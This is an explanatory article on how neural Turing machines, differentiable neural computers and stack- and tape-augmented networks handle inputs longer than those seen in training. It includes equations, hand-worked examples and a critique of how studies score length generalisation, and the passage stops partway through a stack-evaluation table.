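# Length generalisation in memory-augmented neural networks on algorithmic tasks

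## Networks with an external memory, and what longer inputs test

A memory-augmented neural network reads from and writes to a separate memory matrix through learned operations. The matrix works roughly like the RAM in an ordinary computer, and a component called the controller acts as the processor. It takes the input, directs the reading and writing, and produces the output. Researchers train these networks on small algorithmic tasks such as copying a list, sorting it, adding two numbers or evaluating a logical formula. The training examples usually contain only inputs and correct outputs, so the network has to learn a procedure through gradient descent, which adjusts its weights to reduce the error. A network that sorts lists of ten numbers may have learned a general way of sorting or one that works only on lists of that length. Researchers usually test which it has learned by running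 it on longer lists.

Most of the work builds on two designs from Google DeepMind. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, introduced the neural Turing machine (NTM), which finds places in memory by their content and by shifting position. Its successor, the differentiable neural computer (DNC), came from Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, and finds places by content, by free space and by the order of writing. (Other designs replace the freely accessible matrix with a stack, a tape or pointers into the input.)

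### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

Both designs are recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. At step $t$, a recurrent network combines the new element $x_t$ with the state vector $h_{t-1}$ from the previous step to compute a new state $h_t = F(x_t, h_{t-1})$. The function $F$ and its weights stay the same at every step, so the network can run on a sequence of any length. A network trained only on ten-element sequences will still produce an output for a sequence of a thousand elements, but that output may be wrong.

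Plain recurrent networks are hard to train over many steps. Gradient descent has to work out how the error at the end depends on what happened at each earlier step, and that calculation multiplies one factor per step, so the product tends to shrink to nothing or explode. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, eases the problem by carrying a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, which changes mainly by addition. Ofner and Kern (2021), in *State-Space Constraints Improve the Generalization of the Differentiable Neural Computer*, define the LSTM that serves as a DNC controller in their experiments like this:

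$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i[\chi_t; h_{t-1}] + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f[\chi_t; h_{t-1}] + b_f)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o[\chi_t; h_{t-1}] + b_o)\\
c_t &= f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t \tanh(W_c[\chi_t; h_{t-1}] + b_c)\\
h_t &= o_t \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

$\chi_t$ is everything the controller receives at step $t$, the matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ hold the learned weights, and vectors are multiplied element by element. The function $\sigma$ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, so $i_t$, $f_t$ and $o_t$ can act as gates. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the updated cell state is passed to $h_t$.

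When an LSTM's forget gate is 1 and its input gate is 0, the cell state keeps its value for any number of steps. When both gates are 1 and the candidate value is close to 1, the cell state rises by about one at every step, so the cell acts as a counter. If the network was trained on sequences of at most 100 steps, a 500-step input can produce a count about five times as large as any that the weights reading the cell were trained on.

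An LSTM's memory is also fixed in size. With 128 units, its cell state holds 128 numbers, whether the input has five elements or five thousand. Adding units requires retraining and increases the number of weights, which grows with the square of the number of units. An external memory avoids this problem because, as Graves and colleagues pointed out in 2014, the number of weights in an NTM does not depend on the number of memory locations.

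### The memory of the DNC

The DNC's memory is a matrix $M$ with $N$ rows, each a slot that holds a vector of $W$ numbers. At each step the controller receives the current input and the vectors that its read heads fetched at the previous step. It contributes to the output and emits an interface vector containing the data to write, the keys to search with and the gate settings.

A head does not pick a single slot. It spreads its attention over all $N$ of them with a weighting $w$, a list of non-negative numbers that sum to at most 1. Reading returns the weighted sum of the slots:

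$$r_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w^r_t[i]\, M_t[i]$$

Writing erases and then adds, with an erase vector $e_t$ whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and a write vector $v_t$:

$$M_t[i] = M_{t-1}[i]\,(1 - w^w_t[i]\, e_t) + w^w_t[i]\, v_t$$

With all the weight on slot 3, these formulas read or overwrite only slot 3, as a computer would. If the weight is split equally between a slot containing 2 and a slot containing 5, the read returns 3.5, which is in neither slot. The formulas allow this blending because training by gradient descent depends on how shifting a little weight between slots would change the error, and an all-or-nothing choice of slot doesn't provide that information.

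Content lookup compares a key $k$ with every slot. The measure is cosine similarity $D$, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and a softmax turns the similarities into a weighting:

$$C(M,k,\beta)[i] = \frac{\exp\{\beta\, D(k, M[i])\}}{\sum_j \exp\{\beta\, D(k, M[j])\}}$$

The controller sets the strength $\beta$, which is at least 1. Suppose a key matches one slot of six exactly and has similarity 0 to the other five. The matching slot gets a weight of 0.35 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.9998 at $\beta = 10$. Every further slot adds a term to the denominator and slightly lowers the weight of each existing slot.

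Allocation finds room for new data. The DNC keeps a usage figure $u[i]$ between 0 and 1 for each slot. A write pushes it up, and a free gate can bring it down again once a head has read the slot. Sort the slots from least to most used, and let $\phi[j]$ be the $j$th in that order. The allocation weighting is then

$$a[\phi[j]] = (1 - u[\phi[j]]) \prod_{i=1}^{j-1} u[\phi[i]]$$

so that the emptiest slot takes nearly everything. Usages of 1, 0.2 and 0.9, for example, give allocation weights of 0, 0.8 and 0.02. If every slot is full, all the weights are zero and the controller has to free something first. One gate sets the mixture of allocation and content lookup for the write head, and another can switch writing off altogether.

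For the order of writing, the DNC maintains an $N \times N$ link matrix $L$, in which $L[i,j]$ is close to 1 if slot $i$ was the next one written after slot $j$. A second vector, $p$, marks the slot written last, and each write updates the links:

$$L_t[i,j] = (1 - w^w_t[i] - w^w_t[j])\, L_{t-1}[i,j] + w^w_t[i]\, p_{t-1}[j]$$

The bracket deletes old links to and from the slot that the write head is writing to, and the last term adds a link from the slot written just before it. Multiplying the previous read weighting by $L$ moves the read head forwards to the slot written next, and multiplying by the transpose of $L$ moves it back. Each read head blends forward movement, backward movement and content lookup in proportions that the controller sets at each step.

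### Copying (2, 5, 1) by hand

In this example, the memory has six slots, each holding two numbers. The network receives a start signal, then 2, 5 and 1, then an end signal, and must then repeat the three numbers. The following settings, worked out by hand, solve this task.

| Step | Input | Operation | Slot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | write to a free slot | 1 | stores (0, 1) as a mark |
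| 2 | 2 | write to a free slot | 2 | stores (2, 0) |
| 3 | 5 | write to a free slot | 3 | stores (5, 0) |
| 4 | 1 | write to a free slot | 4 | stores (1, 0) |
| 5 | end | look up the key (0, 1) | 1 | finds the mark |
| 6 | none | move to the slot written next | 2 | outputs 2 |
| 7 | none | move to the slot written next | 3 | outputs 5 |
| 8 | none | move to the slot written next | 4 | outputs 1 |

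During writing, $L[2,1]$, $L[3,2]$ and $L[4,3]$ become 1. The key (0, 1) is at right angles to every stored number, whatever its value, so the lookup at step 5 selects the mark. At step 9 there is no link forward from slot 4, so the head reads a vector of zeros, which the controller can treat as the signal to stop.

A controller can store a sequence by writing each number to a free slot, then recall it by moving from each slot to the one written next. These rules work for sequences of any length, as long as slots remain, because they don't depend on the position in the sequence. Another controller might keep a running count in its cell state, store each number with its count as a label, and recall the numbers by counting again from one and searching for each label. If both are trained on sequences of up to 20 numbers, their results are identical up to that length. At the 21st number, the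 counting controller has to write and find a label that never occurred in training.

He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, turn this contrast into a theorem. They define a coordinate as any quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs grow, such as a position, a count or an activity that rises with length, and a coincidence as a match or mismatch between two things, which is always either yes or no, however long the input. They show that for any learner that reads a coordinate while it answers, and any training length, there is a twin that acts identically in every situation the training inputs produce but answers differently on some longer input, so no number of short examples can tell the two apart. The theorem does not determine which twin gradient descent will find, but in one case they give, a Transformer (the architecture behind most language models)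 that reverses strings of 40 symbols without error is at chance by length 50.

A DNC that can follow links may still fail on longer inputs. He and Wu prove their positive result for a machine that matches exactly, and they observe that graded matching, which the NTM uses, weakens with distance and so makes the result depend on distance again. An LSTM controller can also count, even when the task doesn't require it. And even if the network learns the right rule, small errors can accumulate. If each link in the table above were 0.99 instead of 1, and nothing sharpened the weighting between moves, the correct slot would still have 95% of the weight after five moves but only 37% after a hundred. The flaw would therefore be hard to detect when training on short lists.

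### What length generalisation means and why people want it

Length generalisation is correct performance on inputs longer than any used in training, where the lengths used in training are called the training range. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) similarly describes the problem as training on short or simple problems and evaluating on longer or more complex ones. This is stricter than the usual requirement that a network handle unfamiliar examples. A list of twenty random eight-bit vectors contains 160 random bits, so a network learning to copy such lists almost never receives the same one twice. A low training error therefore shows that the network can copy new content, but not that it can copy a list of twenty-one vectors.

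One reason to want length generalisation is that a recurrent network works through its steps in order, so training time rises with sequence length. Ofner and Kern give this as the practical argument for training on short sequences and applying the network to longer ones. The DNC adds to the computation, because tracking the links between its $N$ memory slots exactly takes work proportional to $N^2$ at every step. If the number of slots has to grow in proportion to the input, a sequence ten times as long needs ten times as many steps, each with a hundred times as much work on the links. In 2016, Graves and colleagues offered a sparse approximation that reduces the work per step to the order of $N \log N$, which still grows with the number of slots.

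The other reason concerns what counts as an algorithm. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Algorithm* entry says that an algorithm begins with an arbitrary input out of those possible for it, and its example is the column arithmetic taught in elementary schools. There are a million ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. A table of their sums would pass any test in that range but would be useless for four-digit numbers. Unlike the table, a child who adds column by column, carrying as needed, has a procedure for addition, because the child does the same thing in the fourth column as in the third. A network that fails just past its training range has certainly not learned the column method, though success at twice or five times the training length does not prove that a network will succeed at every length.

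### The experiments of 2014

Training on short sequences and testing on longer ones began with the NTM. Graves and colleagues regarded generalisation well beyond the training data as the hallmark of a learned program, and asked whether a network trained to copy up to 20 vectors could copy 100 with no further training. They compared an NTM with a feedforward controller (which keeps no state of its own between steps), an NTM with an LSTM controller, and a plain LSTM with three stacked layers.

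The NTM has no link matrix. It moves through memory by shifting its weighting to neighbouring positions, for example from slot 7 to slot 8. The shift is a soft mixture of movements. If it gives weight 0.1 to one step back, 0.8 to no movement and 0.1 to one step forward, a weighting focused on one slot spreads over three, and a second such shift leaves only 0.66 on the middle slot. Each head restores the peak by raising the resulting weights to a power $\gamma \ge 1$ and rescaling them.

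For copying, the training sequences held between 1 and 20 random eight-bit vectors, and the memory had 128 slots. The published test outputs at lengths 10, 20, 30 and 50 are confident, with very few mistakes. At length 120 the NTM made a few small errors and one large one, duplicating a single vector and so pushing every later vector back one position. The result looks nearly correct, but a score that compares output and target position by position would count most of the vectors after the duplicate as wrong. The plain LSTM copied sequences up to length 20 almost perfectly but failed on longer ones, and the part it got right at the start shrank as the sequences grew. These results show individual sequences, so they are better evidence of a difference in kind between the networks than of their error rates.

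The researchers reconstructed the NTM's procedure from its pattern of reads and writes. It wrote each vector at the head's location and moved the head one place on. When the end signal arrived, it returned the head to the start and read along the same path. This is close to the hand-made copier above, except that the head moves between neighbouring positions instead of following links. The procedure can hold at most 128 vectors, after which the head wraps round and overwrites the beginning.

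Repeat copy, a variant of the task, shows more about how these networks fail. The network received between 1 and 10 vectors and a repeat number from 1 to 10, and had to output the vectors that many times and then emit an end marker. Both the NTM and the LSTM solved this perfectly within the training range. Graves and colleagues then doubled the sequence length and, in a separate test, the number of repeats. The LSTM failed both tests. The NTM handled longer sequences almost perfectly. When asked for more repeats, it kept copying fairly accurately but lost count, and emitted the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. The researchers attributed this to the network receiving the repeat number as a single scaled value, which does not extend easily beyond a fixed range. In He and Wu's terms, the trained NTM stepped through memory by a rule that held at new lengths, but decided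 when to stop by reading a coordinate.

In associative recall, a network sees a list of items, then one item from that list, and must output the item that followed it. Each item consisted of three six-bit vectors, and the training lists had 2 to 6 items. The NTM reached near-zero error within about 30,000 training episodes, while the LSTM had not reached it after a million. With a feedforward controller, the NTM was almost perfect on lists of up to 12 items, twice the training maximum, and at 15 items its average loss was still below one bit per 18-bit answer. As far as the researchers could tell, it stored a compressed summary of each item, found the summary that matched the query, and shifted one place along.

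The fourth algorithmic task, priority sort, often appears among the NTM's successes, and both versions of the NTM did learn it substantially better than the LSTM. The input was always 20 vectors, each with a random priority between −1 and 1, and the target was always the 16 highest-priority vectors, in order. Graves and colleagues reported no test on longer inputs, so the 2014 results don't show whether an NTM that sorts 20 items can sort 40.

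There is some reason to doubt it. The network appeared to place each vector at a location that was a linear function of its priority, and then to read the locations in order. If those locations were spread evenly over all 128 slots, about 1.5 pairs of vectors would share a slot on average with 20 random priorities, and about 6 pairs with 40. Collisions would therefore increase with length even if the controller carried out the rule perfectly.

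The DNC uses allocation and links to deal with three limitations of the NTM. As Graves and colleagues explained in 2016, an NTM cannot stop blocks of stored data from overlapping, cannot free a slot for reuse, and loses the order of writing as soon as the write head jumps elsewhere. However, Ofner and Kern describe the length generalisation of both designs as limited, and Leon (2026), in *Modular Neural Computer*, mentions a DNC that learned to find the minimum of a short array but did not generalise robustly to substantially longer ones.

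Research on memory has largely moved to language models, and the table of representative systems in *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes neither the NTM nor the DNC. The older designs persist in a smaller literature on learning algorithms, where they can still do very well. In *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, Faria and Candido Junior (2026) trained networks to write out intermediate steps on inputs of up to 40 symbols. At lengths 41 to 120, the best NTM run was perfect on all six tasks, while the best accuracy was 0.65 for Transformers and 0.14 for LSTMs. But only 35% of the NTM runs were perfect, and the step-by-step memory operations remain hard to run in parallel, which makes large-scale training expensive.

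## Setting up the test: tasks, lengths and scores

A test of length generalisation needs a range of training lengths, a set of longer inputs, a score, and a rule for combining the results of several training runs into one figure. Each choice can change the conclusion about the same network. Ofner and Kern made fairly simple choices, so their study is a useful model for reading the others. They posted it in October 2021 and revised it in November 2025 as *State-Space Constraints Can Improve the Generalisation of the Differentiable Neural Computer*.

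Differentiable neural computers (DNCs) with 50 memory slots were trained for 300,000 iterations on inputs of 5 to 15 elements, then tested on inputs of 2 to 100 elements, with 640 samples at each length. Each of the ten trials started from a new random initialisation. The main measure is the longest input at which the median trial scores above 95%.

With 640 samples, each marked right or wrong, a score near 95% has a sampling error of about one percentage point. That could shift the cut-off by a few lengths where accuracy declines slowly, but it is too small to make a failed network appear to work. The variation between trials matters more, and ten trials give only a rough estimate of it.

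The memory can hold only half the elements of the longest inputs, so a network that stores each element in its own slot, like the hand-made copier, must start failing at around length 50, however good its procedure is. Longer inputs also take more steps, so small errors have more time to accumulate. Sorting 15 numerals takes at least 30 steps, 15 to read them and 15 to write them out, while sorting 100 takes at least 200.

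### What the tasks demand

The seven tasks include sorting, searching, rotating a list and evaluating logical formulas. The network reads its input one element per step and must then produce the answer. The tasks share this format but require quite different uses of the memory.

The sorting task uses only five numerals, 0 to 4. Given 3, 1, 4, 1, 0, the network reads for five steps and then has to output 0, 1, 1, 3, 4 over the next five. It can do this by keeping a counter for each numeral and adding one whenever that numeral comes in. After these five inputs, the counters for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand at 1, 2, 0, 1 and 1. The network then outputs the lowest numeral whose counter is above zero, subtracts one from that counter, and repeats until all the counters are at zero.

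Five counters, one per numeral, are enough to sort a list of any length, and an LSTM can count in its cell state. A DNC could therefore pass the sorting test while barely using its memory matrix. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) found that a plain LSTM trained on lists of up to 40 elements, with five possible symbols, could sort much longer ones almost perfectly. The priority sort of 2014 doesn't allow this shortcut, because each priority comes with its own vector. Even with the shortcut, the network has to count higher on longer lists. If the numerals are equally likely, each one occurs 3 times on average in a list of 15 and 20 times in a list of 100.

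In the search task, the network has to find every place where something occurs and report the positions as fractions of the length. Neighbouring positions are about 0.071 apart at length 15 (1/14) and 0.010 apart at length 100 (1/99). To be closer to the right position than to its neighbour, an output must be accurate to within about 0.036 at length 15 and 0.005 at length 100. A network with a typical error of 0.02 would therefore do well throughout the training range but poorly at length 100, even if it found every match.

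Dividing by the length keeps answers between 0 and 1, so the network never has to output a larger number than it did in training. But it also makes each answer depend on the length of the whole list, which isn't available to the network until the input ends. A match ten places along the scale is 10/14, or 0.71, at length 15 and 10/99, or 0.10, at length 100. The network therefore has to keep some record of where each match was and rescale it at the end. So even a network that identifies matches by a rule that works at any length has to read a coordinate, in He and Wu's sense, to answer.

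The circular shift requires the network to find the midpoint of the list. A shift by half the length turns (a, b, c, d, e, f) into (d, e, f, a, b, c), so the answer starts with d, but nothing marks d as special when it arrives. If the list had stopped after four elements, the answer would have started with c. A network could count the elements and halve the count, which again relies on a number that grows with the input. It could also move one read head forward from the start and another backward from the end until they meet. This works at any length, but it needs two heads, reliable links in both directions, and about half as many extra steps as there are elements.

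To evaluate a formula, the network must keep track of nested brackets. The table shows how to evaluate the formula (F and (F or T)) by hand, one symbol at a time. T stands for true and F for false.

| Step | Symbol | Set aside | Working on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | nothing | nothing |
| 2 | F | nothing | F |
| 3 | and | nothing | F and … |
| 4 | ( | F and … | nothing |
| 5 | F | F and … | F |
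| 6 | or | F and … | F or … |
| 7 | T | F and … | T |
| 8 | ) | nothing | F |
| 9 | ) | nothing | F, the answer |

A model has to store the unfinished outer formula at step 4 and retrieve it at step 8. Ignoring the brackets and working from left to right would give "F and F", which is false, then "false or T", which is true, the wrong answer. With deeper nesting, the model has to store several unfinished formulas at once and retrieve the most recent one first, as a stack does. A DNC has no stack, so it has to learn to build an equivalent from slots and links.

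Length is only a rough guide to how hard a formula is. If every operation has two inputs and its own pair of brackets, a formula with $n$ truth values has $4n-3$ symbols. A formula of 13 symbols contains four truth values and nests at most three deep. One of 97 symbols contains 25 truth values and can nest anywhere from 5 to 24 deep. A network that can handle only five levels might therefore do well on long formulas if the program that generates them produces mostly balanced ones, but badly on formulas of the same length if it produces mostly lopsided ones.

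### What a score of 95% means

Per-symbol accuracy is the share of output symbols that are right, and whole-sequence accuracy is the share of outputs with no error at all. They can be very far apart on long outputs. If a network gets each symbol right with probability 0.95 and its errors are independent, it gets all 45 symbols of a 45-element answer right with probability

$$0.95^{45} \approx 0.10.$$

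If a network gets each symbol right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, about 10% of its answers are wholly right at length 45, compared with 46% at length 15 and 0.6% at length 100. To get 95% of whole answers right at length 45, it would need a per-symbol accuracy of about 99.9%.

Errors in these networks are often not independent, so the 10% is only an illustration. Suppose that a network with five possible outputs usually works perfectly but sometimes loses its place completely and outputs random symbols, 20% of which are right. If this happens in one answer out of 16, its per-symbol accuracy is 95%, and 94% of its answers are entirely correct. Another network might get the last two or three symbols wrong every time, which at length 45 also gives about 95% per symbol but no correct answers. The first network seems to have learned the procedure but to carry it out unreliably,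 while the second has a systematic fault. Per-symbol accuracy can't distinguish the two, so it helps when researchers publish both measures or show where in the output the errors fall.

Per-symbol accuracy can also be too harsh. In the NTM's 2014 output at length 120, one duplicated vector shifted all the later ones, so per-symbol accuracy would overstate the error.

Scores also need to be compared with what a network could get by guessing. If the answers are equally common, a random guess is right about 20% of the time with five numerals and about 50% of the time with true or false. A score of 60% is therefore well above chance on sorting but only weak evidence of learning on the formula task.

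Partial strategies can do better than random guessing. In a formula like the one in the table, a network that uses only the first value and the outermost operation can sometimes determine the answer, because "F and …" is false and "T or …" is true whatever the inner brackets contain. If both values and both operations are equally likely, this happens half the time. By guessing at random on the rest, the network would score 75% without evaluating the inner brackets.

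Sorting allows an even better guess. When all five numerals are equally likely, each makes up about a fifth of a long list. A network could therefore ignore the numerals, count only how many there are, and output 0 for the first fifth of its answer, 1 for the next fifth, and so on. By a rough calculation, its per-symbol accuracy would be 79% at length 45 and 86% at length 100, improving with length because the proportions vary less in longer lists. Over lengths 41 to 500, the range that Delétang and colleagues tested, it would average about 90%, which is their threshold for success. Their best Transformer scored 91.9% on sorting, so the score alone doesn't rule out a similar strategy. The LSTM's 99.3% is much harder to explain that way.

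A fixed 95% threshold allows more errors on longer lists. A network can get five symbols wrong in a list of 100 numerals and still score 95%, but a single wrong symbol in a list of 15 lowers the score to 93%. Counters that are slightly off would therefore fail more noticeably on the short list.

For the search task, Ofner and Kern use a different score, the hit rate, which is the share of the true positions that the network finds. If the true positions are the 3rd and the 9th, a network that reports only the 3rd has a hit rate of 50%. One that reports the 3rd, the 9th and the 12th has a hit rate of 100%, because the hit rate doesn't penalise false positions. The networks learned from correct answers, so training didn't encourage them to report extra positions. But networks often behave differently beyond their training range, and if a DNC began to report false matches at length 60, its hit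 rate wouldn't fall. A high hit rate at long lengths therefore shows that the network rarely misses a match, but not how many false matches it reports. A score that counted only answers with exactly the right set of positions would also penalise false matches.

### Knowing when to stop

A network that outputs a list must also decide when to stop. The NTM misplaced its end markers in repeat copy, and a single score for stopping and content would have hidden how well it was still copying.

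*The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) separated producing the right content from ending at the right point. The researchers compared networks trained in the usual way, to predict an end-of-sequence (EOS) token after each training sequence, with networks trained without one. At test time they prevented the first kind from stopping, so both had to continue to the full length and the comparison covered only content.

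One of their tasks used sequences of nested brackets of two types, such as round and square, with a limit on nesting depth. The network has to track which type of bracket to close next. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if the right type received more than 80% of the probability the network gave to closing brackets. All the networks were LSTMs without external memory, and all scored perfectly at lengths within the training range. On sequences about ten times as long, the median scores over five training runs were as follows.

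| Maximum depth | Training lengths | Test lengths | Trained with end token | Trained without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88–116 | 950–1,050 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 184–228 | 1,840–2,280 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 328–396 | 3,280–3,960 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

Training the networks to predict the end of a sequence had made them worse at choosing brackets. To see why, Newman and colleagues plotted the networks' internal states, which formed a cluster for each arrangement of open brackets. In the networks trained with an end token, the states also moved across each cluster as the sequence went on, apparently encoding position. Past the longest training length, they gathered at the edges of the clusters or fell outside them. The researchers argue that predicting the end forced the networks to track length, and that this record of length interfered with the rest of the computation once it went beyond the range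 seen in training.

The networks without an end token still encoded where a sequence could end. A simple classifier, trained afterwards on their internal states, identified the possible end points in the long sequences with an accuracy of 0.92 at depth 4 and 1.0 at the greater depths. For the other networks, its accuracy was 0.90 to 0.97.

Leaving out the end token also helped on SCAN, where a network translates artificial instructions such as "walk left twice" into sequences of actions. The difference was as large as 40% when the researchers supplied the best stopping point. The benefit was less consistent in German-to-English translation.

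Ofner and Kern trained their networks to produce an end signal but ignored it when scoring five of the seven tasks. They still used it for search, where the number of matches varies, with a threshold of 0.8. When the signal is ignored, a sorted list counts as correct even if the network would have stopped too early or gone on too long. A good result on those five tasks therefore shows that the network can produce the right content when something else determines the length.

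It does not undo any damage from learning to stop, because that damage happens during training. If the effect carries over to DNCs, Ofner and Kern's networks might have transferred to longer inputs if they had never learned an end signal. The effect may well be smaller in DNCs, though. In the bracket experiment, training sequences ended only after a long stretch of symbols, so length was a very useful clue to the end. A network that sorts with counters can stop when the counters are empty, and one that follows links can stop when there are no links left, so neither needs the length of the list. Retraining the same DNCs without the end signal would be a fairly easy way to test this.

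### Which weights and which trial to report

A network's weights keep changing during 300,000 training iterations, so researchers have to decide which version to test. They usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at various points and keep the one that does best on a separate set of examples. Ofner and Kern kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on inputs of length 30.

Length 30 is twice the training maximum. The networks never trained on inputs that long, so they still had to learn the procedure from lists of 5 to 15 elements. But performance at lengths up to 30 decided which weights were tested, so those lengths were not wholly unseen. Many checkpoints may do equally well on short inputs and differ widely on long ones. If the loss at length 30 selects one that happens to transfer well, the result shows that training passes through such a solution at some point, but it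 is weaker evidence of where training would have stopped without using that loss. Selecting on this loss probably also favours performance beyond length 30, since a network that fails at 30 is unlikely to succeed at 40.

This matters less for tasks like sorting, where a short program can generate correct examples of any length and testing a few checkpoints at length 30 is easy. But in their revised abstract, Ofner and Kern also recommend their method for cases where long sequences are expensive to acquire. Someone in that position may have no examples of length 30 for choosing a checkpoint. Reporting the score of the checkpoint that does best at length 15 would show readers how much of the transfer depends on the longer examples.

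Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Length Extrapolation in Sequential Models with Pointer-Augmented Neural Memory*, used a milder version of the same procedure, selecting checkpoints on inputs one element longer than the training maximum. The margin is small, but a network that has only memorised how to treat each familiar length may well fail at the next one.

The choice of which trial's score to report can make an even larger difference. Delétang and colleagues trained every network from ten random initialisations, with various settings, and reported the best score on the test lengths, giving means and variances in an appendix. They chose the best score because they wanted to know whether a type of network could learn the right algorithm at all, and one success is enough to show that. Ofner and Kern's median shows how well a network does in a typical run.

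The best score from a batch of runs can suggest that a network solves a task when the median suggests it doesn't. If each run has a 35% chance of success, like the NTM runs of Faria and Candido Junior, a batch of ten will contain at least one success about 99% of the time. The median will count as a success only about 9% of the time, because at least six of the ten runs must succeed for that to happen.

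### Three designs compared

Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, from checking whether a string contains an even number of ones to multiplying binary numbers. Le and colleagues used copying, reversing, sorting and similar tasks on the digits 0 to 9.

| | Ofner and Kern | Delétang and colleagues | Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training lengths | 5–15 | 1–40 | up to about 10 |
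| Test lengths | 2–100 | 41–500 | about 11, 22, 44 and 88 |
| Longest test as a multiple of the training maximum | 6.7 | 12.5 | about 8.8 |
| Runs | median of 10 | best of 10 | mean of 5 |
| Where the answer ends | end signal ignored in five tasks | supplied to the network | network must decide |
| Main figure | longest input above 95% | average over test lengths, success at 90% | average over test lengths |

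Delétang and colleagues give the network the answer's length by adding one blank symbol to the input for every symbol in the answer. The network produces an output at each blank, so its score depends only on content. Le and colleagues require the network to produce its own end token, which makes their test stricter in this respect.

How each study combines scores across lengths is just as important. A network that gives yes-or-no answers perfectly up to length 100 and guesses after that would score 100 on Ofner and Kern's measure, the best possible result. Under the design of Delétang and colleagues, it would be perfect on 60 of the 460 test lengths and score 50% on the rest, an average of about 57%, which counts as a failure. A network that gets 92% of the symbols right at every length from 2 to 500 would count as a success for Delétang and colleagues but would not pass at any length on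 Ofner and Kern's measure.

An average can also hide a sudden drop in accuracy. A network that is perfect up to length 408 and at chance from there to 500 still reaches the 90% threshold. With only four test lengths, as in Le and colleagues' design, a score of about 75% could mean that the network is right three quarters of the time at every length, or that it is perfect at 11, 22 and 44 and fails at 88. A plot of accuracy against length would distinguish these cases, which imply very different things about what the network has learned.

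The scores in one of Le and colleagues' tables appear to be per-symbol accuracies, although the paper calls them sequence-level accuracy, which normally means the share of wholly correct answers. The paper puts a random predictor at around 10%. With ten possible digits, random guessing gets about 10% of individual symbols right, but it would get a whole 11-digit answer right only once in 100 billion attempts. Comparing these scores with whole-sequence results from another study would therefore be a mistake.

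Length ratios also need careful reading because they can use different baselines. In their abstract, Ofner and Kern report that their modified controllers handle inputs up to 2.3 times as long. This matches the ratio of their 39 elements to the unmodified network's 17, so the baseline is the other network's limit. Relative to the training maximum of 15 elements, the ratio is 2.6, because the unmodified network barely got beyond its training range.

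### A checklist for reported results

- What was the longest training input, and is any "times longer" relative to that or to another network?
- Does the score count symbols or whole answers, and does it penalise extra output?
- What would a network score by guessing, or by using only the length of the input?
- Did the network have to decide when to stop, and did it learn to do so in training?
- Which lengths did the researchers use to choose checkpoints and settings?
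- Is the figure the best trial, the mean or the median, and out of how many?
- Does accuracy decline slowly or collapse at one length, and is that length close to the number of memory slots?
- Could a few counters solve the task without any external memory?

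## Choosing the form of memory for the task

A DNC can read or write any slot at any step. Some researchers have given networks more restricted memories, such as stacks, where the network can reach only the top item, and tapes, where it can reach only the cell under its head. These restrictions rule out many procedures that work on short inputs but fail on long ones. They can also rule out the correct procedure, so the best memory depends on the task.

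### How a stack and a tape work

A program can push an item onto the top of a stack, pop the top item off, or leave the stack alone. In a differentiable stack, the controller gives each of these three actions a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Let $a^{+}$, $a^{-}$ and $a^{0}$ be the weights for pushing, popping and doing nothing, $v$ the vector to push, and $S[1]$ the top cell. The new stack is a mixture of the three possible results:

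$$
\begin{aligned}
S_t[1] &= a^{+}_t\, v_t + a^{-}_t\, S_{t-1}[2] + a^{0}_t\, S_{t-1}[1]\\
S_t[i] &= a^{+}_t\, S_{t-1}[i-1] + a^{-}_t\, S_{t-1}[i+1] + a^{0}_t\, S_{t-1}[i] \quad (i > 1)
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose the stack has 4 on top and 7 below it, and the controller pushes 2 with weight 0.9 and does nothing with weight 0.1. The top cell becomes 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2, and the cell below it becomes 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 7 = 4.3. As the weights approach 0 and 1, the mixture approaches an ordinary stack. The same rule updates every cell, so a network that can use a stack five items deep doesn't need to learn anything new to use one fifty items deep. But small errors build up over many pushes and pops, as they do when a DNC follows its links.

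Delétang and colleagues built a network with a stack of this kind, the Stack-RNN, and another with a tape, the Tape-RNN. The tape has five actions. Three of them write at the head's position and then move the head one place left, one place right, or not at all. The other two jump left or right without writing, by exactly the length of the input. If $T_k(M, v)$ is the tape after action $k$, with positions counted from the head, the update is again a mixture:

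$$M_t = \sum_{k=1}^{5} a^{k}_t\, T_k(M_{t-1}, v_t)$$

After a network pushes a, b and c onto a stack, c comes off first. This order suits reversing a string but not repeating it, because the network has to remove c and b to reach a. On a tape, the head can go back to a and leave the other symbols in place.

### A bracketed formula on a stack

One task in the study is to evaluate formulas modulo 5, keeping only the remainder after division by 5. The table shows how to evaluate 2 · (1 − (4 + 3)) with a stack.

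| Symbol | Action | Stack, top first | Controller holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | empty | 2 |
| · | none | empty | 2 · |
| ( | push | 2 · | nothing |
| 1 | none | 2 · | 1 |
| − | none | 2 · | 1 − |
| ( | push | 1 −, 2 · | nothing |
| 4 | none | 1 −, 2 · | 4 |
| + | none | 1 −, 2 · | 4 + |
| 3 | none | 1 −, 2 · | 4 + 3 = 2 |
| ) | pop | 2 · | 1 − 2 = 4 |
| ) | pop | empty | 2 · 4 = 3 |

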